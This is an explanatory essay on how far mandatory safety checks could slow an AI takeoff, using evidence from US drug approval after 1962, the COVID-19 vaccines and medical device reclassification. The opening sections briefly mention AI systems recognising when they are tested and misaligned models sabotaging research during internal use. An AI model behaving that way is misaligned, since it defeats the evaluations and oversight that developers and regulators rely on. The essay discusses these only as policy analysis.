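# How much safety requirements could slow an AI takeoff: evidence from drugs, medical devices and genetic engineering

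## What a takeoff is and how a safety rule can slow a technology

An AI takeoff is a period in which AI capabilities rise from roughly the level of human experts to far beyond it, mostly because AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. In a one-year takeoff, for example, the software a hospital could rent in January would read scans about as well as its radiologists, and the software available in December would outperform every specialist in the building. Several years of ordinary progress could happen in that one year. A law requiring developers to prove each new system safe might stretch the takeoff to two, five or ten years, or it might have no effect if it applied at the wrong point in the process.

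People in the AI industry have begun to ask for some kind of slowdown. In 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to help develop the tools for one, according to *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that capabilities should advance more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up. This is usually called pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast companies develop AI systems above a stated level of capability.

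Automated AI research, which drives a takeoff, means AI systems designing, training and testing their successors. In a partial form that is already routine, an engineer describes an experiment and a model writes the code for it. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models, which could hardly program at all four years earlier, now produce most of the software written inside the leading AI firms. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in late 2026 that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it historically had, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at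 Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

An alignment check is a required test or argument meant to show that an AI system will behave as its developers and the law intend. Such a test is like a driving test, in which an examiner watches someone drive for half an hour and infers how they will drive for decades. The inference is less reliable for AI because a capable system may be able to tell that it is being tested.

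An approval regime forbids a product or activity until a regulator accepts evidence about it. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes such a regime for AI, in which the regulator bases its decision on experiments with the product itself and the ban may cover development as well as sale. New prescription drugs are the familiar example. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is responsible for the safety and effectiveness of drugs and medical devices (FDA, *What We Do*). A company cannot sell a new drug until the FDA has accepted the trials and approved it, and device makers must submit information to the FDA before they first put a device on the market.

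### Four ways a rule can slow a technology

The slowdown factor of a rule is the time a given amount of progress takes under the rule, divided by the time it would take without it. A factor of 1 means the rule has no effect. Suppose a takeoff would last twelve months without a safety rule and pass through four generations of models, each helping to build the next. A rule could have four effects on this takeoff, which people arguing about regulation tend to conflate even though they behave quite differently as the technology speeds up.

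A fixed delay is a wait of the same length for every generation, however fast the rest of the work goes. If a twelve-month takeoff has four generations, and each must wait one month for its check with nothing useful happening during the wait, the takeoff lasts sixteen months and the slowdown factor is 1.33. In general, the slowdown factor is (T + N × d) / T for a takeoff of T months with N generations and a delay of d months each. One month is a realistic figure for present-day testing. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* reports that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. METR had access to OpenAI's GPT-5 for about four weeks before its release.

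Companies can adapt to a fixed delay. If they pack the same progress into two large generations, they wait only twice and the factor drops to 1.17, but examiners get fewer chances to check the technology, and each check covers a bigger jump. Practice also shortens the wait. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, recalled in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that turning a raw language model into a reasonably well-behaved assistant took about nine months for GPT-3 and later about three, because the team could reuse data and code. More important for a takeoff, he warned that more capable models will at some point need different techniques, and the old shortcuts will stop helping.

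A proportional cost takes a constant share of money, computing power or time. If a company must spend a quarter of its computing power on safety work, and progress is proportional to what is left, the same twelve months of work again take sixteen. The slowdown factor is 1 / (1 − s), where s is the share. It will be smaller if research has diminishing returns to computing power, because losing a quarter of the machines would then reduce the speed by less than a quarter. The slowdown also depends on which budget the share is taken from. In Leike's example, alignment work costs 1 percent of the budget for developing a new system. If that work becomes eleven times as expensive, it comes to only 11 percent, which on a fixed annual budget means a slowdown factor of about 1.1.

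A safety rule can also stop projects from starting, because the expected cost of approval makes them a poor investment. If ten equally productive projects would have driven the takeoff and the rule deters four of them, the other six need twenty months instead of twelve to make the same progress, a slowdown by a factor of 1.67. This effect is the hardest to observe, since an application that nobody files leaves no waiting time to measure. Its size depends on which projects are deterred. Losing four weak projects that would have supplied a tenth of the progress slows the takeoff by a factor of only 1.11, while losing one that would have supplied an indispensable step could slow it by far more than that project's share of the work. AI has few developers at the frontier, so a single withdrawal could slow progress considerably, or only a little if the companies mostly duplicate one another's work.

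A ban on the research itself stops progress while it lasts. If work then resumes exactly where it left off, a six-month ban makes twelve months of progress take eighteen, a factor of 1.5. But the AI Futures Project, which proposes a temporary pause as a stopgap, concedes that companies could stockpile data for later training and that people would keep finding efficiency improvements in the meantime. If researchers make up half of the lost time this way after the ban ends, the factor is 1.25.

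The table repeats the same four rules for a takeoff that would cover the same ground in three months.

| Effect | Example | 12-month takeoff | Factor | 3-month takeoff | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed delay | One month for each of four generations | 16 months | 1.33 | 7 months | 2.33 |
| Proportional cost | A quarter of computing power | 16 months | 1.33 | 4 months | 1.33 |
| Projects never started | Four of ten equal projects | 20 months | 1.67 | 5 months | 1.67 |
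| Ban on research | Six months, complete | 18 months | 1.5 | 9 months | 3.0 |

A rule that adds a fixed delay slows a technology proportionally more when the work itself is faster, while a rule that takes a fixed share of resources slows it by the same proportion at any speed. A delay that is negligible for a drug that takes a decade to develop could therefore account for most of the length of a takeoff. Stretching a one-year takeoff to two years would require a fixed delay of three months per generation, or a rule that takes half of all resources. Stretching it to ten years would require 27 months per generation, or 90 percent of resources.

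Real checks blur these categories because a developer can fail them. A one-month test is a fixed delay for a system that passes. If no system passes, the same test amounts to a ban until somebody works out how to build one that does. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic and writes on the alignment problem, would rather have standards that apply again at each new level of development and that developers have a real prospect of meeting. He thinks it misleading to picture restraint as a single pause after which the race resumes. The delay under such standards depends on how hard alignment turns out to be, so a legislature cannot set its length in advance.

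### Release checks and development checks

The one-month delay in the example slows the takeoff only if it falls between one generation and the next. A company must pass a release check before it sells or publishes a model, and a development check before it uses the model to build a successor. The distinction hardly matters for most goods, such as cars, because they do not help to design their successors. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) cites crash tests for cars, choking tests for toys and clinical trials for medical devices, where testing before sale makes sense because the main danger is to the customer.

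A new AI model can do that, so its most important user is the company that built it. If the law requires only a one-month check before each of the four generations is released, the public gets the last model in month thirteen, but the takeoff inside the company still takes twelve months, so the slowdown factor is 1. Anthropic began using a first version of Claude Mythos internally on 24 February 2026 and had still not released the model to the public four months later, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from the AI Futures Project's notes blog. That delay was voluntary, but a legally required delay to public release would also have let internal research continue.

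A release check can still slow AI development slightly. Sales pay for computing power, so a company that cannot sell a model has less to spend on the next one. Competitors also learn from released models, by using them in their own research or by training on their outputs, so a delay in release slows them down. *Beware delaying public deployment* treats this slowing as plausibly the strongest argument for delay. It still tentatively opposes delay unless internal use slows too, because a widening gap between internal and public models leaves the public and most of government with an outdated picture of what AI can do. METR objects that testing before release does not address theft of the model, misuse by employees, or a misaligned system that sabotages research while the company uses it internally. METR nonetheless considers such testing probably necessary.

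Two proposals from November 2026 show how a small change of wording can turn a check on release into a check on development. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) would forbid a developer to use a model internally, except for safety testing, until a set number of days after registering it with an auditor. The wait would be ten days at first and might later rise to ninety. *If it's not safe for the public* (Jacob Brinton, 2026) would let companies use only publicly released models in their own research, so every check on release would also be a check on development. Both proposals depend on someone being able to see what a company does with its own models on its own machines. *Certified Safe* puts unsanctioned use, including internal use, first among the challenges facing an approval regime for AI.

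### The safety tax

How long a rule delays a technology is different from how much safety work the technology needs. The extra investment needed to make a technology safe, compared with building it without regard to safety, is called the safety tax or alignment tax. *Alignment Tax*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, includes developer time, computing power and lost performance as well as money. A company can do some of the extra work without losing any time, for instance by hiring a second team to work alongside the first. A badly designed rule can also cause a long delay without making the technology any safer.

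In *Safety tax functions* (2024), Owen Cotton-Barratt lets the safety tax vary with the power of the technology. Some problems have a solution that people can keep applying cheaply, as builders do with fire-resistant materials even in much larger buildings. Others, like computer security, require new spending as long as the technology keeps changing. In his usage, a constant tax of 10 percent means that developers can stay safe by spending a tenth as much on safety as on capabilities. On a fixed budget, that is a slowdown factor of 1.1.

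For AI, Cotton-Barratt expects the required tax to peak when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent, past human level but not vastly beyond it. Systems about as clever as people have few ways to cause a catastrophe on their own, since their makers still hold most of the power. Strongly superintelligent systems should arrive after their predecessors have worked out much of the theory of alignment. Between these two stages, capabilities research may outpace safety research because success in capabilities is easier to measure and therefore easier to automate. Cotton-Barratt is not very confident in this picture. The predicted fall in the tax after the peak seems to be its weakest part, since the tax falls only if the moderately superintelligent systems did their alignment work honestly and well.

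If he is right about the peak, it matters when the slowdown happens, which the slowdown factor doesn't measure. Suppose nine months of the twelve-month takeoff require a 10 percent tax and the three most dangerous months require 100 percent, a dollar on safety for every dollar on capabilities. Meeting both requirements would stretch the takeoff to about sixteen months. A flat tax of one-third would also stretch it to sixteen months, but the tax would be higher than needed for nine months' worth of progress and far too low for the rest. The AI Futures Project makes a similar objection to fixed shares of computing power, including those it proposes, because they gain most of their extra time at fairly low capability levels, when the time is worth less.

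### Why look at regulated industries

Every number in the examples above is an assumption, and nobody can yet measure it for AI because no takeoff has happened. Forecasting models have so far been a poor substitute for measurement. Lifland and colleagues used METR's estimate to infer that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their model-based forecasts had put the chance of a speed-up that large by that date at under 4 percent.

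Approval rules, by contrast, have a long record. Governments have tightened and loosened them on known dates, as the United States did for drugs in 1962, and economists have spent decades counting what companies developed before and after. The comparison with AI is imperfect because of the distinction between release and development. The FDA approves products but notes that it does not approve the companies or laboratories behind them, and no drug helps to invent its successor. The industrial record can therefore show how long regulators take, what share of a budget goes to compliance and how many projects companies abandon under enforced laws. It offers much less evidence about what happens when the product under review is also the main researcher.

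## Drugs: fewer new products and longer testing after 1962

American companies needed the FDA's permission to sell a new drug well before 1962, but it was fairly easy to get. Congress introduced the requirement in 1938, the year after an anti-infective drug dissolved in a chemical relative of antifreeze killed more than 100 people. The FDA's historian John Swann recounts in the agency's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962* that the company had tested the mixture for taste and colour but not for safety, and that no law required safety tests. From 1938 a company had to show that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked, and could start selling it if the FDA raised no objection within sixty days.

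### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

The 1962 amendments to this law began as a bill about prices. Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee opened hearings on the drug industry in 1959 because he was interested in its prices. During the hearings, a former drug company executive said that some heavily advertised products didn't work. Kefauver introduced a bill in 1961 that would also have given the FDA more control over drug trials. The industry, the American Medical Association and many medical researchers opposed it, and the White House did not support it at first.

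Thalidomide changed the politics of drug regulation. A German company introduced the sedative in 1956, firms sold it in more than 40 countries, and pregnant women took it for morning sickness. In late 1961 a German paediatrician and an Australian gynaecologist independently traced a wave of severe limb defects in newborns to the drug. Swann puts the worldwide toll at 8,000 to 10,000 cases, plus an unknown number of stillbirths. In the United States, an FDA medical officer, Frances Kelsey, had been refusing to approve thalidomide since 1960 because she thought the evidence in the application was closer to testimonials than to clinical research. Kefauver's staff leaked her story to the Washington Post in July 1962, and Congress passed the amendments that October.

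Requiring proof of efficacy would not have kept thalidomide off the market, because it did work as a sedative. The old safety rule had already kept it off the American market. The old law was weakest at the testing stage. According to *Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on drugs for rare diseases, a company could distribute an experimental drug freely to qualified investigators as long as the label described it as experimental. Thalidomide's American licensee had sent it to more than 1,000 doctors, who gave it to 15,000 to 20,000 patients. The FDA found 17 affected births in the United States, about ten of them from these supposed trials.

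Under the amendments, companies had to prove efficacy as well as safety, through well-controlled studies run by qualified experts. In practice that came to mean randomised trials in which neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting the drug. Companies also had to send the FDA the results of animal tests and a plan for human testing before giving a new drug to anyone, and trial participants had to give informed consent, with some exceptions. According to the FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*, the agency's silence no longer counted as approval, and it had to make a decision within 180 days or however long its review required. By the crude figures used in Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas's *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978), the average wait for that decision rose from seven months before 1962 to 27 months from 1967 onwards.

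### Peltzman's estimate

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman tried to estimate how many new drugs Americans would have had without the 1962 amendments. His paper, *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, counts new chemical entities, which are active substances never marketed before, and excludes new combinations, brand names and dosage forms of existing drugs.

Peltzman fitted a statistical model to new drug introductions from 1948 to 1962. According to *Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm*, an essay by critics of the agency reposted by Marotta On Money, the most important of the model's three variables was the size of the prescription drug market two years earlier. A large market encourages companies to spend more on research, which at the time took roughly two years to produce a new drug. The model matched the pre-1962 numbers quite well. Peltzman then used it to forecast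 introductions after 1962 as if the law had not changed, and compared the forecast with what companies actually introduced.

The model predicted about 41 new chemical entities a year, close to the pre-1962 average of 40, but the actual average was 16. Peltzman attributed the whole gap of 25 drugs a year to the amendments. By his estimate, they slowed the introduction of new drugs by a factor of about 2.6 (41/16), so the industry needed a little over two and a half years to introduce as many as it would otherwise have introduced in one.

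He also estimated the change's effect on patients by weighing the value of the missing drugs against the money people saved by not buying ineffective ones. The net loss was equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10 percent on all prescriptions, according to *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021). The loss was small relative to the 61 percent fall in new drugs because patients could still buy every drug already on the market, and those made up most of their purchases in any given year. The slowdown factor excludes existing drugs, so it measures the pace of innovation and is a poor guide to how well patients were doing.

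The forecast is weak evidence for so large a claim. It is based on fifteen annual observations, and as Grabowski and colleagues point out, the model includes only influences on demand, such as the number of prescriptions and spending on doctors' services. If drugs became harder to discover after 1962 for reasons unrelated to the law, the resulting shortfall would still look like an effect of the law.

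### Other explanations for the decline

One such reason was that the easiest drugs to discover might already have been found. Alexander Schmidt, who headed the FDA in the 1970s, argued that doctors already had antibiotics, diuretics, tranquillisers and drugs for high blood pressure, so a new compound was less likely to improve on an old one. The diseases that remained were the ones biologists understood least. He also noted that approvals were falling in England, France and Germany, where the American law did not apply.

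Another economist, Martin Baily, had tried in 1972 to separate this effect from regulation. He related the number of new drugs per research dollar to whether the 1962 rules were in force and to the number of new drugs in earlier years, a rough gauge of how much companies had already found. Both seemed to matter, and the coefficient on regulation implied that the rules alone had multiplied the cost of a new drug by 3.8. When Grabowski and colleagues added data from 1970 to 1974, Baily's gauge of exhausted opportunities was no longer statistically significant, and the new coefficient on regulation implies that the rules multiplied the cost by more than 9. Because the results changed this much with five more years of data, they are not much use for measuring either effect.

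The thalidomide disaster could also have slowed the industry without any new law. The economist Stanley Lebergott told a Senate subcommittee in 1973 that doctors had become warier of new drugs and companies more afraid for their reputations. Companies would have developed fewer adventurous drugs, he said, even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing" for a couple of years. An executive at the drug company Eli Lilly said that toxicology had become more sophisticated and more expensive, and that companies would have adopted much of the new testing anyway to protect themselves from lawsuits.

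Another objection is that patients lost little from the fall in new drugs, because the missing drugs may have been useless. The evidence on this conflicts. Peltzman examined ratings from hospitals, state welfare panels and the American Medical Association, which suggested that less than 10 percent of new drugs were ineffective, both before and after 1962. He also reasoned that if doctors had been learning from experience that new drugs were worthless, sales would have dropped after launch, and that the drop should have been smaller once the FDA was checking efficacy. But sales of new drugs held up no better after 1962 than before.

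The FDA's assessment was much harsher. Congress had ordered a review of all the drugs approved on safety grounds alone, and by 1984 the agency had concluded that about one-third of those approved between 1938 and 1962 were ineffective. This figure is not quite comparable with Peltzman's, since the FDA reviewed thousands of formulations and he counted new substances. Some drugs may also have failed the review because nobody had run a good trial of them. But if the FDA's figure is right and applies to Peltzman's forecast, about 27 of the 41 drugs a year that companies would have introduced would have worked. If all 16 of the actual drugs worked, the slowdown factor falls from 2.6 for all drugs to 1.7 for useful ones, which is still substantial.

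Counting new drugs also gives a minor sedative the same weight as the first effective drug for a fatal disease. Schmidt claimed in 1974 that the rate of truly important new drugs had hardly changed in 22 years. Grabowski and colleagues reply that experts disagree on which drugs were important, and that most academic lists show a decline. They use sales as an imperfect measure of importance instead. The average new drug of 1967–71 earned $3.2 million a year in its first three years, against $1.7 million for those of 1957–61, so quality, as buyers judged it, may have risen. But only 76 new drugs appeared in the later five years, compared with 233 in the earlier five. The later group sold about 40 percent less in total, in a market that had roughly doubled, and its share of all prescription drug sales was 5.5 percent, compared with 20 percent for the earlier group. Sales don't reflect the full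 value of a drug that saves a few hundred people with a rare disease, but nothing in these figures suggests that better drugs made up for the smaller number.

### Britain as a control

To isolate the law's effect, Grabowski and colleagues looked for a country where the other explanations applied but the American amendments did not, and Britain came close. Thalidomide had affected Britain directly, so fear of another disaster should have been at least as strong there as in the United States. British companies also relied on the same science and faced the same shortage of easy discoveries. In 1963 Britain began reviewing the safety of drugs before sale, which the United States had done since 1938, but Britain did not require formal proof of efficacy until 1971.

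They measured productivity as the number of new drugs discovered in a country's laboratories and introduced there, per million dollars of research spending about five years earlier. They left out imported discoveries because American companies sold many of their drugs in Britain, so a drop in American discoveries would have lowered the British total too. The same problem probably affects Peltzman's comparison with Britain. He found that American introductions fell 54 percent relative to British ones, a slowdown factor of about 2.2. That estimate is too low if his British count included American discoveries.

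American companies spent about $4 million on research for each new drug in 1960–61 and about $26 million in 1966–70, in constant 1963 dollars, a roughly sixfold increase. In Britain the figure rose nearly threefold, from about $2.5 million to $7 million. If American spending would have risen as fast as British spending without the law, then the law roughly doubled the research cost of a new drug.

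A regression refines this calculation. The economists estimated

log(N/E) = −0.49 − 0.85 D − 0.10 T₁ − 0.15 T₂

where N is the number of new drugs in a year and E is the research spending that led to them. D switches from 0 to 1 when the new rules begin, and T₁ and T₂ are time trends before and after 1960. They did not estimate the last coefficient from American data. They set it to the rate at which British productivity was falling, about 15 percent a year, so that D would pick up only the part of the American decline that Britain did not share. A coefficient of −0.85 means that the rules multiplied the cost per drug by e^0.85, or 2.3. Other versions, which used the FDA's average approval time in place of the on-off switch or allowed for the lengthening of drug development, gave figures as low as 1.8. The economists attributed more than one-third of the total rise in costs to regulation.

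If the research budget is fixed, doubling the cost per drug halves the number of new drugs a year, so this study implies a slowdown factor of 1.8 to 2.3. This is lower than Peltzman's estimate of 2.6 and more believable, because it does not count a decline that also happened in Britain as an effect of the law.

The authors tried to err on the low side. They treated the whole British decline as unrelated to regulation, although Britain had tightened its own rules in 1963 and British companies developed many drugs with the American market in mind. They also held research spending fixed, even though the amendments made research less profitable, which would discourage companies from starting projects. Another economist, David Schwartzman, estimated that the return on drug research fell from 22.8 percent a year in the early 1960s to 6.6 percent for drugs introduced between 1966 and 1972.

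Some features of the study, however, weaken its evidence that the 1962 amendments reduced output. The British baseline covers only two years, 1960 and 1961. The variable D switches on at the start of 1962, although Congress did not pass the amendments until October, so the model attributes nearly a year of low output to them before they passed. By 1970–74 the gap between the countries had also almost closed. Compared with 1960–61, productivity was down by a factor of 8 in the United States and nearly 7 in Britain. Grabowski and colleagues suggest that Britain's decline caught up because Britain tightened its own rules in 1971. That fits their account, but the same worldwide decline may have reached Britain later.

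### Mulligan's reassessment

Nearly fifty years after Peltzman, Casey Mulligan, an economist at the University of Chicago, returned to Peltzman's question with newer cases. Nobody can say which diseases Peltzman's 25 missing drugs a year would have treated, so Mulligan looks for cases where it is easier to see what people lose because of an approval rule. He does not recalculate the number of drugs lost after 1962.

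Generic drugs are one such case. They are copies of off-patent drugs that doctors have used for years, so a long approval process does little to protect patients from drugs that don't work. Yet in 2015 the median generic took 42 months to approve, although the law allows 180 days. In 2017 the FDA began prioritizing drugs with few manufacturers, and approvals rose from 54 to 73 a month. Retail drug prices, which had risen 3.7 percent relative to other prices over the previous two years, fell 1.5 percent over the next two. Mulligan concedes that other changes, such as a fall in enrolment in the public insurance programme Medicaid, may have contributed. He puts the net benefit of easier generic entry between 2012 and 2020 at about 1 percent of what a drug earns under patent. That is probably less than the roughly 8 percent loss Peltzman calculated for the 1962 amendments.

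His other case is the COVID-19 vaccines, and he concludes from both that Peltzman was right. The figures on generic drugs support a narrower claim, that a slow approval queue can be costly when there is little left to learn about the product. They don't show how many new drugs the efficacy rule prevented.

The number of new drugs has since recovered. The FDA approved an average of 23 a year from 1980 to 1992 and 45 a year from 2012 to 2022 (Seoane-Vazquez, Rodriguez-Monguio and Powers, *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*, 2024). These totals include biological products such as antibodies, which Grabowski and colleagues left out of their counts. Without them, the recent average is 32. The industry took half a century to get back near the 41 a year that Peltzman had forecast for the 1960s. Nobody knows how many drugs the FDA would approve today without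 the efficacy rule, so the recovery does not show that the slowdown factor has returned to 1.

### Where the years go

Longer testing doesn't necessarily reduce the number of drugs launched per year. If every drug takes five years longer, a company can run more projects at once and, after the initial delay, launch as many per year as before. In an AI takeoff, each product has to be finished before work on the next can start, so longer testing would also mean fewer products per year.

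The time needed to bring a drug to market rose even more steeply than the cost attributed to regulation. In figures assembled by Grabowski and colleagues, the average time from first spending to sale rose from two and a half years in the mid-1950s to eight years in the early 1970s. Longer FDA review accounts for 20 months of the increase. The other 46 months came from longer development, mostly before the agency had an application to review. Grabowski and colleagues call regulation a commonly accepted cause of the longer lag, but they don't estimate its share.

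Drug development today follows a fixed sequence. Chemists make a compound, and researchers test it in cells and animals. This takes about two and a half years from the first synthesis, not counting basic research on the disease. Phase 1 trials then check the drug's basic safety in people, and phases 2 and 3 test whether it works. For drugs that succeeded between 2011 and 2020, *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* gives 2.3 years for phase 1, 3.6 years for phase 2, 3.3 years for phase 3 and 1.3 years for the regulatory process.

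Human trials therefore take about seven times as long as the FDA's review. If the FDA had decided every application on the day it arrived, the whole process would have shrunk from about 13 years to just under 12. Seoane-Vazquez and colleagues found that the median review time fell from 26.6 months before 1992, when Congress first let the agency charge companies fees for reviewing drugs, to 9.9 months after 2012. Development as a whole has not sped up to match. Clinical development reached a median of ten years in 2025, according to IQVIA's *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026).

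Other countries show much the same pattern. AJMC's *Drug Development-to-Reimbursement Timelines Show Little Progress Over a Decade* (2026) reports a median of 9.3 years from the start of trials to insurance coverage in the United States, 8.9 in Germany, 9.8 in Switzerland and 11.1 in France. Clinical development took up the largest share of that time in all four countries. Companies often use the same trials to apply in several countries, so the similarity is weaker evidence than it would be if each country's trials were separate.

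Regulation accounts for only part of this time. Companies would run some trials even if no law required them, because they want to know whether a drug works before they spend money on selling it, and doctors want to know before they prescribe it. They run other trials only because the FDA requires them. The industry's record doesn't show how much time these required trials add. Development took two and a half years in the 1950s, but that figure is a poor guide because the science of testing has changed so much since then.

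How long a trial takes depends largely on what researchers have to prove. They can tell within days whether an antibiotic has cleared an infection. To test a drug meant to prevent a second heart attack, they must give it to many patients and wait for some of them to have one. The pharmacologist William Wardell found that in the years after 1962, new drugs reached the United States later than Britain, and that the lag was much greater for heart drugs than for antibiotics. Grabowski and colleagues suggest that this may be because efficacy is much easier to prove for an antibiotic.

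The FDA can shorten the wait by approving a drug for a serious disease based on an early sign, such as a shrinking tumour, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. Under this route, called accelerated approval, the company has to confirm the benefit after the drug is on sale. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* reports that drugs on this route, particularly those for rare diseases, finish their trials about three years sooner. *Clinical development and marketing application review times for novel orphan-designated drugs*, a study of rare-disease drugs approved between 2020 and 2023, found a median of 7.2 years of clinical development, but the cancer drug adagrasib, which had accelerated approval and two other fast-track designations, needed only 2.9. Saving three years is more than the FDA could achieve by cutting its review time to zero, but doctors start prescribing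 the drug before anyone knows whether it helps patients live longer.

### The COVID-19 vaccines

The COVID-19 vaccines show how much a process like this can be shortened when governments and companies badly want speed. Mulligan gives the main dates. The American company Moderna chose the genetic sequence for its vaccine on 13 January 2020 and had made a first batch for trials by 7 February. A volunteer received the first dose on 16 March. The FDA authorised Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December and Moderna's on 18 December, 340 days after Moderna chose its sequence.

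Few experts had expected a COVID-19 vaccine so soon. In March 2020 the director of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases told the Senate that a vaccine would take at least a year to a year and a half, largely because approval took so long. The drug industry's trade association called 12 to 18 months a best case, and the New York Times published a timeline that ran to 2034.

The table compares Moderna's vaccine with a typical drug, using the figures above. Moderna started the vaccine's final trial on 27 July and applied for authorisation on 30 November.

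| Stage | Typical drug | Share of total | Moderna's vaccine | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before human trials | 2.6 years | 20% | 63 days | 19% |
| Human trials | 9.2 years | 70% | 259 days | 76% |
| Agency review | 1.3 years | 10% | 18 days | 5% |
| Total | 13.1 years | | 340 days | |

The whole process ran about fourteen times faster than usual, but each stage took about the same share of the time. Most of it still went into human trials and very little into the FDA's decision. The comparison overstates the speedup for two reasons. First, scientists had already worked for years on this type of vaccine and on related viruses, so the 63 days leave out most of the discovery. Second, the FDA initially gave Moderna's vaccine an emergency authorisation, which requires less evidence than full approval. The vaccine received full approval only in January 2022.

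Much of the saving came from overlapping steps that companies normally take one after another. A drug company usually finishes a trial, studies the results and decides whether the next one is worth the money. IQVIA lists the gaps between trials among the causes of slow development. Moderna started its second trial in late May, while it was still following the volunteers from the first, and its final trial of about 30,000 people two months later. Meanwhile, factories were already producing the vaccine. FDA staff also reviewed parts of the evidence as they arrived. The agency allows this practice, called rolling review, for other urgent drugs too.

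Overlapping steps is expensive because most drugs fail. A company that builds a production line before it has trial results will probably have to write it off, so it normally waits. In 2020 the US government took over much of this risk through Operation Warp Speed, a $20 billion programme that paid for research and manufacturing and ordered doses in advance. By the end of December, companies had made and distributed at least 14 million doses in the United States. Without the money, the authorisation might have come just as early, but there would have been far less vaccine to distribute.

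Mulligan nevertheless regards the process as too slow. He estimates that each six months of delay cost the United States about $0.47 trillion counting only deaths, based on 500,000 deaths a year, a vaccine that prevents 90 percent of them and a value of $2.1 million per life. Including the cost of closed schools and businesses raises the figure to between $0.7 trillion and $2 trillion. He assumes that the vaccine works, which nobody knew until the final trial's results came out in November. Americans also could not have had the vaccine in February even if the FDA had required no trials, because Moderna had only a small batch. The ten months between that batch and the authorisation are therefore an upper limit on the delay caused by the testing rules, and the true delay was probably a good deal shorter.

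Some of the waiting could not have been shortened with more money. Moderna's vaccine required two doses 28 days apart, and the FDA wanted at least half the volunteers observed for two months after the second dose to check for side effects. The trial also had to wait for people to catch the virus. Moderna's first results were based on 95 infections, 90 of them among volunteers who had received a placebo, and these accumulated quickly only because the epidemic was surging that autumn. In a quiet season the same trial would have taken longer, unless researchers had infected volunteers on purpose. The final trial took 126 days from its first injection to the application. Even if Moderna had enrolled all 30,000 people on the first day, it would still have needed about 88 days.

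## Medical devices: what happened when requirements were lowered

The 1962 drug amendments applied to every new drug in the United States at once, so economists had to look abroad for a comparison. Medical devices allow comparisons within one country, because over several decades the FDA lowered its requirements for some kinds of device but not for similar ones. Economists have also compared the first device of a kind with those that followed it, and American rules with looser European ones.

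### Three classes of device

Congress gave the FDA broad authority over medical devices in 1976, after a contraceptive device called the Dalkon Shield had injured several thousand women. The law divides devices into three classes by risk. For most Class I devices, such as tongue depressors, a company only has to register its facility with the FDA. For a Class II device, such as an infusion pump, the company usually has to show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Laboratory tests and perhaps a small clinical study are typically enough. Class III includes devices that keep people alive or could seriously harm them, and new kinds of device whose risks the FDA doesn't yet understand. These generally need clinical trials and full approval. About 2 percent of device types are in Class III, 56 percent in Class II and 41 percent in Class I.

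*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) takes its cost estimates for these routes from a 2010 survey of 204 medical technology companies by Josh Makower and colleagues. On average, the companies estimated that the Class II route added $24 million in FDA-related costs and a ten-month delay. For Class III, they estimated FDA-related costs of $75 million, out of about $94 million for the whole path from concept to approval. These averages probably overstate what the rules cost an established manufacturer, because most of the companies were at an early stage, and companies with little experience of the FDA tend to wait longer for its decisions. Some may also have counted trials they would have run anyway.

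As with drugs, testing takes longer than the FDA's review. *Characteristics of Pivotal Trials and FDA Review of Innovative Devices* (Rising and Moscovitch, 2015) looked at 27 devices for unmet medical needs that the FDA had approved under priority review, and found that the main trial lasted a median of three years. *Market of First Launch for High-Risk Therapeutic Medical Devices* found that the FDA's review took a median of just under one year for 230 high-risk devices approved between 2013 and 2023.

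### From Class III to Class II

Parker Rogers, an economist at Indiana University, compiled a record of every device type that the FDA moved to another class between 1980 and 2015. His main evidence on strict rules comes from twelve types that the FDA moved from Class III to Class II on its own initiative, including soft contact lenses, digital mammography machines and spinal fusion implants. He separately analysed the moves that companies had petitioned for, because patents for those devices jumped in the very year of the announcement. Companies may petition when they already have something to sell, which would exaggerate the effect of the rule change.

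Rogers used a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose patents for a reclassified device rise from 8 to 20 a year, while patents for similar devices that stayed in their class rise from 8 to 10. The method attributes 10 of the 12 extra patents to the reclassification and the other 2 to industry-wide trends. Because the FDA made its changes in different years, he built a separate comparison for each one and then combined, or "stacked", them into a single estimate. This keeps devices that the FDA had already reclassified out of the comparison group for later ones.

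The result depends on choosing good comparisons, so Rogers used three sets. The first consisted of devices that had similar numbers of patents and submissions to the reclassified devices before the change. The second consisted of devices for the same ailments, such as extended-wear contact lenses, which stayed in Class III when the FDA reclassified daily-wear lenses. The third consisted of devices that the FDA reclassified only after the study period. In the decade before the change, the reclassified devices and the matched devices in the first set had shown similar trends. Companies would also have found the timing of reclassification hard to predict. The FDA took about ten years to announce the change for contact lenses, largely because the evidence it needed was in manufacturers' confidential applications.

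After the move to Class II, patents rose by about 140 percent and submissions of new devices to the FDA by about 315 percent, relative to the matched devices. The patents also seem to have been better, since later patents cited them two to three times as often and investors valued them about twice as highly. One was for a soft contact lens that led to the ACUVUE brand, and Rogers values that patent at $930 million.

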